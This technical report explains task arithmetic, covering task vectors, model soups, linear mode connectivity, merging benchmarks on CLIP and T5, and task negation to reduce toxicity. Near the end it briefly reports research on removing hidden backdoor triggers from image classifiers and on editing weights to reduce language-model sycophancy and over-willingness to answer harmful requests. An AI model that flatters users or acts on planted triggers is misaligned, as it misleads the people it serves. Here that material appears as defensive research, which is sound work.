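# Task arithmetic: adding, subtracting and merging the weight changes of fine-tuned models

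## Fine-tuned models and the differences between their weights

Task arithmetic is a method for changing what a trained neural network does by adding and subtracting weights, the numbers it learned in training, without training it again. Suppose one copy of a language model is fine-tuned to write summaries and another to answer legal questions. Subtracting the original model's weights from each copy's leaves two lists of changes. Adding both lists to the original should ideally give one model with both skills, and subtracting a list from the original should weaken whatever that copy had learned. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) set out the method under this name.

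### Weights, fine-tuning and LoRA adapters

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions, with simple nonlinear steps in between. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and the layout of the chain, including the number of layers, their width and how they connect, is its architecture. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss function, which measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples.

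Developers usually train a model in two stages. Pre-training uses a very large, general dataset and accounts for most of the cost. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights and continues training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. The fine-tuned weights are the pre-trained weights plus a change. If fine-tuning updates every weight, the change contains as many numbers as the model has weights. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, that is 175 billion numbers for every new task.

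*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) represents the weight change with far fewer numbers. Many of a network's weights are stored in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA has the same shape as W. The layer then computes with W + BA. For a square matrix 12,288 numbers wide, as in GPT-3, a full change has about 151 million entries, while B and A with an inner width (the "rank") of 4 have about 98,000 in total. B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins. When LoRA was applied to only some of the matrices in GPT-3's attention layers, the stored file for a task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

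The stored pair of matrices is a LoRA adapter. Hu and colleagues also pointed out that a user can add the product BA to the frozen weights, then switch tasks by subtracting it and adding another task's product. This is already arithmetic on fine-tuning changes, but a safe kind, because each swap only reproduces a model that was already trained. Task arithmetic also creates new models without training them.

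### The task vector and the scaling coefficient

Write θ₀ for all the weights of the starting model, laid out as one long list, and θ₁ for the weights after fine-tuning. The task vector is the difference, weight by weight:

τ = θ₁ − θ₀

To apply it, multiply it by a number λ, the scaling coefficient, and add the result to a model's weights:

new weights = θ + λτ

If θ is the starting model, λ = 1 gives exactly the fine-tuned model and λ = 0 leaves θ unchanged. Setting λ = 0.5 moves the weights halfway to the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ moves them away from it. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing values on held-out examples, so the method needs some data but no further training.

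A model with two weights can show the operations. Suppose its starting weights are (2, 1). Fine-tuning gives (3, 1) on task A, (2, 3) on task B and (3, 2) on task C. Subtracting the starting weights gives the task vectors (1, 0) for A, (0, 2) for B and (1, 1) for C.

| Operation | Calculation | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Addition of A and B, λ = 1 | (2, 1) + (1, 0) + (0, 2) | (3, 3) |
| Addition of A and B, λ = 0.5 | (2, 1) + (0.5, 0) + (0, 1) | (2.5, 2) |
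| Negation of A, λ = 1 | (2, 1) − (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Analogy, C + (B − A), λ = 1 | (2, 1) + (1, 1) + (0, 2) − (1, 0) | (2, 4) |

The analogy in the last row is for four tasks related as "A is to B as C is to D", where training data for D is missing. For example, Ilharco and colleagues tried classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative (D) without any labeled Yelp reviews. They trained the model on labeled Amazon reviews (C) and, separately, to predict unlabeled text from Amazon (A) and from Yelp (B). The difference B − A should roughly capture how Yelp writing differs from Amazon writing, so adding it to C should adapt the sentiment classifier to Yelp. They gave the sentiment vector (C) its own scaling coefficient because weighting it more heavily worked better.

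### Why the models must match

The models must share an architecture because the operations pair each weight in one model with the weight in the same position in the other. Even a model and its own fine-tuned copy can differ in layout. If fine-tuning adds a new output layer, for example to sort images into ten categories, the starting model has no corresponding weights to subtract. Ilharco and colleagues avoided this problem by using models that need no new layer, such as text-to-text models.

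The shared starting point also matters because two networks can compute the same function with different weights, and averaging those weights can destroy the function. For example, a small network with two hidden neurons can return its input x unchanged. The first neuron receives x and the second receives −x. Each neuron passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, and the output is the first neuron minus the second. Swapping the two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function the same but changes both sets of weights from (1, −1) to (−1, 1). Averaging the original and swapped networks makes every weight zero, so the resulting network outputs zero for every input.

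Large networks have this problem on a much larger scale. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) explains that reordering the neurons in a layer leaves the network's function unchanged if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. A layer with only ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders. Two networks trained from different random weights will almost never end up with the same order, so the neuron at position 57 in one has no particular relation to the neuron at position 57 in the other. Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights mostly avoid this problem, because pre-training has already given each neuron its role and fine-tuning changes the weights comparatively little.

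Task arithmetic normally uses models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model, but this is not a strict requirement. Matching algorithms can search for a reordering that lines up the neurons of two models. *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (2023) uses such a reordering to transfer the changes from one model's fine-tuning to a differently pre-trained model. After some further fine-tuning, the receiving model ended up in nearly the same region of weight space as if it had been fine-tuned directly, though mild barriers still separated it from the reordered source model. Models with a common start are usually easy to find. In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues counted over 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that all came from one version of the language model BERT.

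### The straight line between two models

Even if two good models have matched neurons, the weights between them may perform badly. The usual test measures the loss or error rate along the straight line between the two models, (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, as α goes from 0 to 1. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues defined the error barrier as the highest error on this line minus the average error of its two ends. If the barrier is about zero, the two models have linear mode connectivity, and researchers say they lie in the same "basin" of low loss.

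Frankle and colleagues found that identical starting weights are not enough to keep error low along the line between two trained networks. They trained two copies of an image classifier from the same random weights and changed only the random order and alteration of the training images. For every network but the smallest, error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing. They then had the two copies share the first part of training before the split. This rise in error nearly disappeared after a shared stretch of 3% of training for a small network and 20% for a larger one (ResNet-50). Two of the networks gave the same result when the copies had a full-length training run after the split, so having less time left to drift apart does not explain the effect in those networks.

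Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights share a long stretch of training, so one would expect them to be connected. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) found this for image models. Pairs fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights had no barrier between them, on tasks as different as photographs, quick drawings and chest X-rays, while pairs trained from random weights had one. The fine-tuned pairs were also closer together. On the drawings, the distance between them was 219, compared with 777 for the pairs trained from random weights.

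A standard inequality, given in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), shows why closeness helps. The loss at the midpoint between two models exceeds their average loss by at most K/8 times the squared distance between them, where K limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For a large K, the bound guarantees very little. Distance is probably not the whole explanation, since the two distances in the chest X-ray experiment by Neyshabur and colleagues were fairly similar (200 and 255).

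*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found a counterexample in text models. It compared BERT classifiers fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights, on the same data, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Only the random seed differed, which set the order of the data and the initial weights of the new output layer. Some pairs of models still had large barriers between them. The models fell into two clusters, and each model was connected to those in its own cluster but not to those in the other. The clusters matched different ways of solving the task. Models in one cluster relied on whether the two sentences shared words, regardless of order, while models in the other took syntax into account. This difference barely shows on ordinary test data, so finding it required specially built sentence pairs.

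The output layers in this experiment started from different random values, so the runs shared slightly less of their starting weights than two models in task arithmetic normally would. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat a common start as a guarantee. Theory has not settled the matter since. Song and Zheng call shared pre-trained weights the most important factor in merging large language models, and list as an open question why the basin around those weights is wide enough to hold so many different fine-tuned models.

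### Model soups

Averaging fine-tuned models was an established technique before task vectors were named. Developers commonly fine-tune a model many times with different training settings, keep the best run and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the weights from these runs instead. A "uniform soup" averages every run. A "greedy soup" adds runs to the average one at a time, from best to worst, and keeps each one only if it does not lower accuracy on held-out data.

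Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on paired images and text, 72 times on ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark. The best single run scored 80.38%. Averaging the weights of all 72 runs (the uniform soup) scored slightly less, 79.97%, while averaging a selected five (the greedy soup) scored 81.03%. On five test sets with unusual images, such as sketches, the gain was larger, with the greedy soup scoring 50.75% against 47.83% for the best single run. A greedy soup of a much bigger model, ViT-G, scored 90.94% on ImageNet, against 90.72% for the single run that did best on held-out data. With BERT on four text tasks, the benefit was at most 0.7 points, and there was none on two of the tasks. The uniform soup failed mainly where some runs had used high learning rates (large training steps), and in those cases the researchers found barriers between models.

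A soup is a special case of task addition, because the average of k fine-tuned models equals the starting model plus all k task vectors, each multiplied by 1/k. But the models in a soup have all learned the same task, and their average only has to do that task well. Combining different tasks is harder because the merged model has to do several tasks well.

### Adding weights and adding behaviors

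Adding task vectors is easy to confuse with adding behaviors. Task vectors can always be added if they have equal length, like any other lists of numbers. The behaviors add only if the combined model shows the effect of each fine-tuning as if the other had never happened, and one has to run the model and check its outputs to find out whether it does.

The two-weight model shows that the effects of two weight changes may not add, even when the changes are to different weights. Suppose the model multiplies its input x by the first weight and then multiplies the result by the second. With the starting weights (2, 1), the output is 2x. Fine-tuning on A gives weights (3, 1) and an output of 3x, an increase of 1x. Fine-tuning on B gives (2, 3) and 6x, an increase of 4x. If these effects added, the combined model would output 7x. Its weights are (3, 3), so it outputs 9x, and the extra 2x is the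 interaction between the two changes. If the model instead multiplied two separate inputs by its two weights and summed the results, the effects would add exactly. Real networks stack many layers, each working on the output of the last, so interactions like the one in the first model can arise in many places.

Linear mode connectivity does not fill this gap, because most of the evidence above concerns two runs on one task, and it covers only the line between them. In the example, that line runs from (3, 1) to (2, 3), and its midpoint (2.5, 2) is task addition with a scaling coefficient of 0.5. Addition with a coefficient of 1 gives (3, 3), which is not on the line. Neither is the result of negation, which moves from the starting model in the direction opposite to fine-tuning.

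In an early comparison of weights with behaviors, Wortsman and colleagues tested their soups against ensembles, which run every model separately and average the outputs. If averaging weights had the same effect as averaging behaviors, the two should perform alike. Their accuracies were similar at low and moderate learning rates, but the ensembles were more accurate at high ones. Ensembles also improved calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right), while soups did not.

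The rest of this report covers two questions. The first is when separately trained behaviors, whether skills at one task or broader tendencies such as toxicity, combine additively. The second is what we can learn about how the network stores these behaviors when they don't. The results on BERT classifiers suggest that the second question is worth asking, because a barrier in weight space separated models that had learned different rules for the same task.

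## Adding weight differences to combine skills

Task addition is the most direct test of whether separately trained skills combine. Ilharco and colleagues tried it on image classifiers and text models, and their procedure is still commonly used. *A Spectral Framework for Universal Proxy Regularization in Model Merging* (2026), for example, applies it to the same kind of image model.

### The procedure

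The image experiments used CLIP, an open-vocabulary model, meaning that it can sort images into any list of classes supplied as text. It turns each class name into a row of numbers and picks the class whose row best matches the image. These rows serve as the output layer, so a new task needs no new weights.

The eight tasks were recognizing car models (Cars), textures (DTD), traffic signs (GTSRB), handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), everyday scenes (SUN397) and two kinds of satellite image (EuroSAT and RESISC45). Merging them takes five steps:

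1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the pre-trained model on each task. Ilharco and colleagues trained each copy for 2,000 steps of 128 images and kept the output layer frozen.
2. Subtract the pre-trained weights from each copy to get its task vector.
3. Sum the task vectors.
4. Multiply the sum by a scaling coefficient, add it to the pre-trained weights, and measure accuracy on held-out images. Repeat for every coefficient from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and keep the best.
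5. Measure the chosen model's accuracy on each task's test set.

All the task vectors share one coefficient because choosing a separate one for each of eight tasks, from 21 possible values, would mean testing about 38 billion combinations. The best shared value varied a lot between merges, but values from 0.3 to 0.5 were often close to the best. A coefficient of 0.3 adds less than a third of each weight change, so a good result at that value does not show that the full changes would combine well.

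In the last step, the merged model gets the right list of class names for each test set. This makes the step easier because the model never has to identify which of the eight tasks an image belongs to.

### Normalized accuracy

Some tasks are harder than others, so researchers usually compare the merged model with the model fine-tuned on each task alone. For T tasks, normalized accuracy is

(1/T) × the sum over tasks of (merged model's accuracy ÷ single-task model's accuracy)

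*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) reports results for merging eight LoRA adapters trained on these same tasks for a ViT-B/32 image model. On EuroSAT, the merged model scored 48.3%, which is 48.8% of the single-task model's score of 99.0%. On SUN397, it scored 62.9%, which is 97.5% of the single-task model's 64.5%. This ratio averaged 63.7% across the eight tasks.

The high ratio on SUN397 is misleading, because an unmodified CLIP model of this size scores slightly higher than the merged model on that task (63.2%, as measured by Ilharco and colleagues). Over all eight tasks, the merged model's normalized accuracy of 63.7% corresponds to an accuracy of about 51%, against 48% for unmodified CLIP. If the adapters started from that same CLIP model, merging them gained only about three points over no fine-tuning.

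Normalized accuracy needs a baseline because, relative to the fully fine-tuned models of 2022, the unmodified ViT-B/32 already scores about 55% and the larger ViT-L/14 about 69%. The measure also rises if the single-task models get worse while the merged model stays the same. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (Horoi, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) therefore reported plain accuracy when comparing models fine-tuned for different lengths of time.

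### Results on the eight image tasks

Ilharco and colleagues first added every pair of task vectors. The merged models kept 98.9% normalized accuracy on average over their two tasks. The researchers also fine-tuned the same model five times on MNIST and five times on EuroSAT, using different random seeds, and merged all 25 MNIST-EuroSAT pairs. The choice of seeds made little difference to the result.

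Ilharco and colleagues then tried all 256 subsets of the eight vectors and measured each merged model on all eight tasks, including those whose vectors they had left out. The best model reached 91.2%, compared with 99.4% for joint training on the eight datasets. They noted that the best merge often leaves out some of the available vectors, so adding all eight may do worse.

The 2022 paper doesn't give a model size alongside its figures for pairs and for the best merge. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, added all eight vectors in three sizes of CLIP. The ViT-B models have roughly 86 million weights and ViT-L about 300 million. The number after the slash in a model's name is the width in pixels of the patches it cuts an image into.

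| CLIP model | Accuracy before merging | Accuracy after adding all eight | Normalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.4% | 71.4% | 76.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2% | 75.5% | 80.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.4% | 85.1% | 88.8% |

The 91.2% most likely comes from the large model, ViT-L/14, because it is close to that model's result and far above the other two. The figure for pairs probably comes from the large model too. The large model does better partly because it was better at the tasks before any fine-tuning, but also because it keeps more of the improvement from fine-tuning after merging. In the 2022 measurements, fine-tuned models averaged 90.2% for ViT-B/32 and 94.0% for ViT-L/14. By those figures, merging delivered about 55% of the improvement from fine-tuning in the small model and 70% in the large one.

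Average accuracy across all eight tasks rises with each added task vector, because the merge covers more of the tasks. But normalized accuracy averaged over only the tasks in the merge falls as the merge grows. This second average measures interference, and it falls even though the task vectors are nearly orthogonal, which Ilharco and colleagues had offered as a reason why they can be combined.

### Adding downloaded text models

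For text, Ilharco and colleagues downloaded six models that other people had fine-tuned from T5-base, a text-to-text model with 220 million weights. The tasks included judging film reviews, answering questions and summarizing news. Merged pairs kept 96.7% of the single-task scores on average. Results varied more than for images, and some merged models beat the specialized ones. Ilharco and colleagues suspected that some of the variation came from high learning rates used to fine-tune the downloaded models.

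A second text experiment tried to improve one skill at a time. The researchers fine-tuned a separate T5-base model for each of four tasks: recognizing paraphrases, logical entailment, grammatical sentences and sentiment. They then tried adding the task vector from each of 427 compatible models on Hugging Face to each of their own models, using held-out data to choose which vector to keep and at what strength. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6, with gains of 0.2 to 0.8 points on the four tasks.

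This is a small gain for such a wide search. The coefficients tried included zero, which leaves the model unchanged, so the search was unlikely to make a model worse. It showed that hundreds of vectors sometimes include a helpful one, but not how a typical vector would affect the model.

### Analogies as a test of additivity

In the Yelp and Amazon example from the previous section, the analogy estimates the missing task vector for Yelp sentiment, τ_D, as τ_C + τ_B − τ_A. Rearranging the terms gives the error of this estimate:

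τ_D − (τ_C + τ_B − τ_A) = (τ_D − τ_B) − (τ_C − τ_A)

On the right, τ_D − τ_B is the difference in weights between learning sentiment and learning to predict text on Yelp, and τ_C − τ_A is the same difference on Amazon. The error is zero if the two are equal, which means that the effects of domain and skill on the weights do not interact. In the two-weight model from the previous section, the analogy predicts a task vector of (0, 3) for D. If fine-tuning on D gives (0, 3), there is no interaction, and if it gives (1, 3), the interaction is (1, 0).

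Ilharco and colleagues tested the analogy in both directions with three sizes of T5. They compared each resulting model with one fine-tuned on labels from the other domain and one fine-tuned on labels from the target domain.

| Target | T5 size | Trained on the other domain | Analogy | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Small | 88.6% | 89.9% | 91.1% |
| Yelp | Base | 92.3% | 93.0% | 93.4% |
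| Yelp | Large | 95.0% | 95.1% | 95.5% |
| Amazon | Small | 87.9% | 89.0% | 90.2% |
| Amazon | Base | 90.8% | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| Amazon | Large | 94.8% | 95.2% | 95.5% |

The analogy improved accuracy in all six cases and closed between a fifth and four fifths of the gap to a model trained with real labels. The gap was never more than 2.5 points, though, because sentiment in Amazon and Yelp reviews is so similar. High accuracy also doesn't show that the equation holds exactly, since many different weights can classify reviews well. In addition, the experiment gave the sentiment vector extra weight, while the equation weights all three vectors equally. The results support approximate additivity for two closely related domains.

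Sketches and photographs differ more. Ilharco and colleagues split 125 kinds of object that appear in both ImageNet and a collection of human drawings into two halves. This gave four groups: photographs and sketches of each half. To make a model recognize one group without training on it, they combined the vectors from the other three. If dogs stand for one half and lions for the other, they made the lion-sketch vector by adding the dog-sketch and lion-photograph vectors and subtracting the dog-photograph vector.

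Accuracy rose by an average of 3.4 points over the unmodified model across the four groups and three sizes of CLIP, about as much as from labeling a hundred examples. Nearly all of the gain was on sketches, where accuracy rose by 3.0 to 8.1 points depending on the model and the half. Accuracy on photographs rose by at most 0.9 points, but CLIP already recognized 86% to 96% of them.

The reported comparison was only with the unmodified model, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from the analogy. Adding only the vector for dog sketches might also help with lion sketches, by teaching the model about drawings. There is some evidence that the subtraction helped. When the researchers gave each vector its own coefficient, the best value for the subtracted vector averaged 0.28, close to the 0.32 for each of the two added vectors. If the subtraction had been useless, its best coefficient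 would probably have been near zero.

Another experiment used a well-known analogy from word vectors: king is to man as queen is to woman. The models were fine-tuned on 50 images of each category, all labeled "something", so that CLIP could not use what it had already learned about the words. Combining the weight changes from three categories by analogy raised accuracy on the fourth from zero to between 30% and 69% in ViT-B/32, and to at least 96% in ViT-L/14. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by about a point. Because every category had the same label, the model only had to distinguish a queen from the ImageNet classes, not from a king. Training only on pictures of women might have produced much of the improvement, so the experiment is weak evidence of additivity.

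### Learning rate and training length

How each model is fine-tuned also affects how well it merges. Ilharco and colleagues varied the learning rate when fine-tuning ViT-L/14 on MNIST and EuroSAT, and found that higher rates reduced the single models' accuracy gradually and the merged model's more steeply. They therefore advised caution with high rates.

Later work found that very low learning rates can also make merging less effective. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?*, merged pairs of small image classifiers trained on the same task and measured the gain over a single model. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, models trained at a learning rate of 0.2 gained a median of 1.2 points from merging. Models trained at 0.01 gained only 0.2 points, even though the single models were about equally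 accurate.

They traced the effect to random noise in the training steps, which is roughly proportional to

learning rate ÷ (batch size × (1 − momentum))

Batch size is the number of examples in each step, and momentum is the share of earlier steps that carries over into the next. The gain from merging rose with this quantity up to a point and then fell. Merges of CLIP models for different tasks also did best with moderately high noise, but those models merged less well with models trained at other noise levels. These findings are compatible with the 2022 result if that test covered only the range where the gain falls.

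Training length has a similar effect. In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors quickly settled into their final direction, and that merges of MNIST and EuroSAT stopped improving after a few hundred of the 2,000 steps. They saw stopping early as a way to save computing time. Horoi and colleagues found that the extra steps make merged models worse. On the eight image tasks with ViT-B/32, task arithmetic scored 72.7% after 256 steps and 69.8% after 2,048, while the single-task models improved from 88.4% to about 90%. With T5-base on seven text tasks, the merged model's score fell from 73.7% to 70.1% over the same interval. T5 models of up to 3 billion weights showed the same pattern. The drop was larger with LoRA adapters, where task arithmetic on the image tasks fell from 67.0% at 128 steps to 61.1% at 2,048.

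Their explanation is that late training mostly memorizes unusual examples. After the first 100 steps, the hardest 10% of the training images accounted for over half of the total loss. To measure memorization, they compared a model's confidence on an image with that of models not trained on it. For the hardest images, this difference grew from 0.21 at step 256 to 0.45 at step 2,048, while for easy ones it stayed near zero. Merging then undid much of this learning. More than half of the images that a model got right before merging and wrong afterwards were among the hardest 30%. Over the same period, sign conflicts and other measures of overlap between the task vectors increased. Removing the hardest images from training still made merges worse, so some of what the models learn from them must survive merging.

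Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, found a more mixed pattern in Qwen 3.5 language models with 0.8 to 4 billion weights. They trained LoRA adapters for five domains and saved checkpoints at training lengths from 0.25 to 5 times the one that gave the lowest held-out loss. Task arithmetic on mathematics worked best with the shortest training, but other domains tolerated moderate overtraining. Methods that discard part of each task vector before merging did best with overtrained models, the opposite of what Horoi and colleagues had found. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest their larger models and higher LoRA rank as possible reasons. Given the results of both studies, an earlier checkpoint is worth testing for plain task arithmetic.

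### Closed-vocabulary classifiers and language models

Most image classifiers are closed-vocabulary models, which cannot turn class names into an output layer and so need a new one trained for each task. Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard (2024), in *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models*, extended task addition to these models. For each of the same eight tasks, they first trained an output layer while keeping the rest of the network (the encoder) frozen, a step called linear probing. They then froze the output layer and fine-tuned the encoder. Finally, they added the encoders' task vectors and attached the matching output layer for each test.

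The results for ViT-B/16 with different kinds of pre-training were:

| Pre-training | Linear probing alone | Task addition | Normalized accuracy | Best coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in hidden image patches (MAE) | 62.8% | 63.1% | 73.0% | 0.05 |
| Labeled images (ImageNet-1k) | 72.1% | 73.8% | 82.0% | 0.05 |
| Labeled images (ImageNet-21k) | 80.7% | 81.7% | 89.3% | 0.05 |
| Unlabeled images (DINO) | 82.2% | 82.2% | 90.9% | 0 |
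| CLIP's image encoder (LAION-2B) | 86.0% | 89.6% | 94.5% | 0.15 |

The high normalized accuracies come mostly from the output layers. Adding task vectors gained at most 3.6 points over linear probing. For DINO, the best coefficient was zero, so its 90.9% involves no merging. When Hazimeh and colleagues instead trained the output layer and encoder together, normalized accuracy fell to between 27% and 59% for models of this size.

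Linear probing is also a strong baseline for open-vocabulary models. With the same CLIP encoder and CLIP's own text-based output layers, task addition reached 72.4% on the eight tasks. Linear probing, which trained eight output layers on the unmodified encoder, reached 86.0%. However, each of those layers only works for its own list of classes.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, questioned using held-out data to choose coefficients. They tested merged CLIP models on nine image tasks, and merged Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with up to 4 billion weights on four language tasks. For each, they set aside a tenth of the training data and used it either to search for the best coefficients or to fine-tune the merged model. Fine-tuning worked better for every merging method and model, and in the image tests it did so even with one example per class.

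On ViT-B/32, this fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a task-arithmetic merge with default coefficients by 17.7 points. Yang and colleagues split the weight change into the part that different coefficients could have produced and the remainder. The first part alone lowered accuracy by 0.04 points, so the improvement required weights that no weighted sum of the task vectors could produce. On the image tasks, fine-tuning the original CLIP model on the same small dataset beat task arithmetic with tuned coefficients. Fine-tuning the merged model worked better still, so the task vectors contributed something that the small dataset could not.

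## Subtracting weight differences to remove a behavior

To weaken a behavior by task negation, developers first have to train a model that shows more of it. To reduce toxicity, for example, they train a toxic model and subtract its task vector from the starting model.

### Extrapolation beyond the starting model

Fine-tuning moves the weights from θ₀ to θ₁. Negation gives

θ₀ − λτ = (1 + λ)θ₀ − λθ₁

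Subtracting the weight difference gives the fine-tuned model θ₁ a negative coefficient, so the result lies on the line through both models but beyond the starting model θ₀, whereas an average would lie between them. This extrapolation assumes that a trend between θ₁ and θ₀ continues past θ₀, into weights that no training run has reached.

The two-weight model from the first section shows how the assumption can fail. It multiplies its input by both weights, and fine-tuning on task A raises its output from 2x to 3x. Subtracting A's vector with λ = 1 gives 1x, and λ = 2 gives zero. With λ = 3 the output is −1x, so too large a coefficient reverses the behavior instead of removing it. Fine-tuning on task C changes both weights. Subtracting C's vector brings the output to zero at λ = 1, but back to its original 2x at λ = 3.

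Nobody knows in advance which of a model's weights make it toxic, and they are hard to find in a model that is rarely toxic. Fine-tuning on toxic text avoids this search by producing a weight change that makes toxicity more likely. Negation then subtracts that change from the original weights, on the assumption that the reverse change makes toxicity less likely.

Gradient ascent tries to remove a behavior more directly, by training the starting model to raise its loss on the unwanted examples. For a single step of plain gradient descent, this gives the same result as fine-tuning on those examples and subtracting the weight change, because reversing a downhill step gives an uphill step of the same length. The methods differ from the second step on, because they compute their gradients at different weights. Fine-tuning steps tend to shrink as the model gets better at the task and its loss nears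 a minimum. Gradient ascent makes the model worse at the task, and because the loss has no maximum, training can go on damaging the model indefinitely.

### The 2022 tests on CLIP

Ilharco and colleagues tested negation on the eight image tasks and three sizes of CLIP from the previous section. They measured accuracy on the task to forget (the target), averaged over the eight tasks, and on ImageNet, the control task. They compared negation with gradient ascent and with a random vector whose length in each layer matched the task vector's.

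| Model | Target, B/32 | Target, B/16 | Target, L/14 | ImageNet, B/32 | ImageNet, B/16 | ImageNet, L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.3% | 55.2% | 64.8% | 63.4% | 68.3% | 75.5% |
| Fine-tuned on the target | 90.2% | 92.5% | 94.0% | 48.2% | 58.3% | 72.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 2.7% | 1.9% | 3.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 16.3% |
| Random vector | 45.7% | 53.1% | 60.9% | 61.5% | 66.0% | 72.9% |
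| Negation | 24.0% | 21.3% | 19.0% | 60.9% | 65.4% | 72.9% |

In ViT-L/14, negation lowered target accuracy by 45.8 points and ImageNet accuracy by 2.6. The random vector lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but target accuracy by only 3.9 points, so the direction of the task vector matters as well as its size. If the two edits used similar coefficients, most of the ImageNet loss may result from how far the weights moved. Gradient ascent removed the target skill more completely but also destroyed most of the model's other abilities.

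Negation did not remove the target skills entirely. The edited ViT-L/14 still scored 19% on average over these eight tasks, while random guessing would score about 5%.

The ImageNet results also show that subtracting a task vector does not simply reverse the effects of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning ViT-B/32 on the target tasks lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 15.2 points, and subtracting the task vectors from the pre-trained model also lowered it, by 2.5 points.

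### The 2022 tests on GPT-2

In the second test, Ilharco and colleagues tried to reduce a language model's tendency to write toxic text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8 and subtracted the resulting vector from the original weights. They had each model write a thousand texts and scored these with an automatic toxicity classifier. As a control, they measured each model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.

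| Model | Toxic texts | Average toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 0.56 | 16.6 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | 0.45 | over 10 billion |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Random vector | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Negation | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |

Negation cut toxic texts from 48 to 8 per thousand and raised perplexity slightly. The random vector had no effect. The model trained with gradient ascent produced no toxic texts, but its very high perplexity means that it could no longer predict ordinary English.

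Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments (toxicity score below 0.2) is the more important baseline because most developers would try it first. It raised perplexity slightly more than negation did and left 18 toxic texts in a thousand, compared with 8 for negation. That difference is only just larger than one would expect from sampling noise, so this single comparison shows a modest advantage for negation at best.

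Subtraction may have an advantage over fine-tuning on good examples because those examples do not always reveal what is wrong with a model. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) applies negation to image classifiers trained on corrupted data, including data with hidden triggers that cause a wrong answer. The method fine-tunes the model on a few corrupted examples to strengthen the fault, then subtracts the resulting weight change. Fine-tuning on clean data did not reliably remove the triggers, and its weight change was nearly orthogonal to the vector that the method subtracts. A model can classify clean images correctly while still responding to the trigger, so training on those images does little to change the relevant weights.

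### Contrastive weight vectors

A model fine-tuned on toxic comments learns their short, informal style as well as their toxicity. The task vector includes both, so subtracting it also pushes the model away from that style.

A contrastive weight vector is meant to cancel this shared part. Developers fine-tune one copy of the model toward a behavior and another toward its opposite, using the same kind of text. Suppose both updates contain a shared part s, and the behavior part b appears with opposite signs:

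τ₊ = s + b

τ₋ = s − b

τ₊ − τ₋ = 2b

Subtracting a multiple of 2b from the model should then weaken the behavior, and adding it should strengthen it.

Any two vectors fit these equations, with s as half their sum and b as half their difference. The method assumes that b contains the whole behavior and nothing else. If the examples of flattering answers are longer than the examples of blunt ones, b will also encode length. Subtraction also doesn't cancel the random variation in each training run. If this variation is independent and equally large in the two runs, it is about 1.4 times as large in the difference as in one vector, but the behavior part doubles, so the behavior still stands out more from the noise. Interaction between b and s is another problem, because both copies learned b in weights that had also moved by s, while the edit applies b to a model without s.

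Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, built contrastive vectors from pairs of small fine-tuning runs and used them to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They compared this with activation steering, which adds a vector to the network's intermediate results while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Editing the weights often carried over better to situations unlike the training examples, and it changed the behavior further before general abilities declined. Strong enough edits still reduced those abilities.

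Fierro and Roger also worked with models that had become more sycophantic, or too willing to answer harmful requests, as a side effect of fine-tuning for another task. Weight arithmetic partly reversed these changes while preserving the improvement on that task. The partial reversal suggests that a direction learned from a small separate dataset captures some, but not all, of what the other fine-tuning did to the model.

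### Side effects on related knowledge

The control tasks used in 2022 were very different from the behaviors that negation removed. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs of objects, and a Wikipedia article has little in common with an abusive comment. The survey *SoK* (2025) predicts that negation will work when the unwanted task is unrelated to the tasks the model should keep, or contradicts them. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) proves a related bound for nearly orthogonal task vectors.

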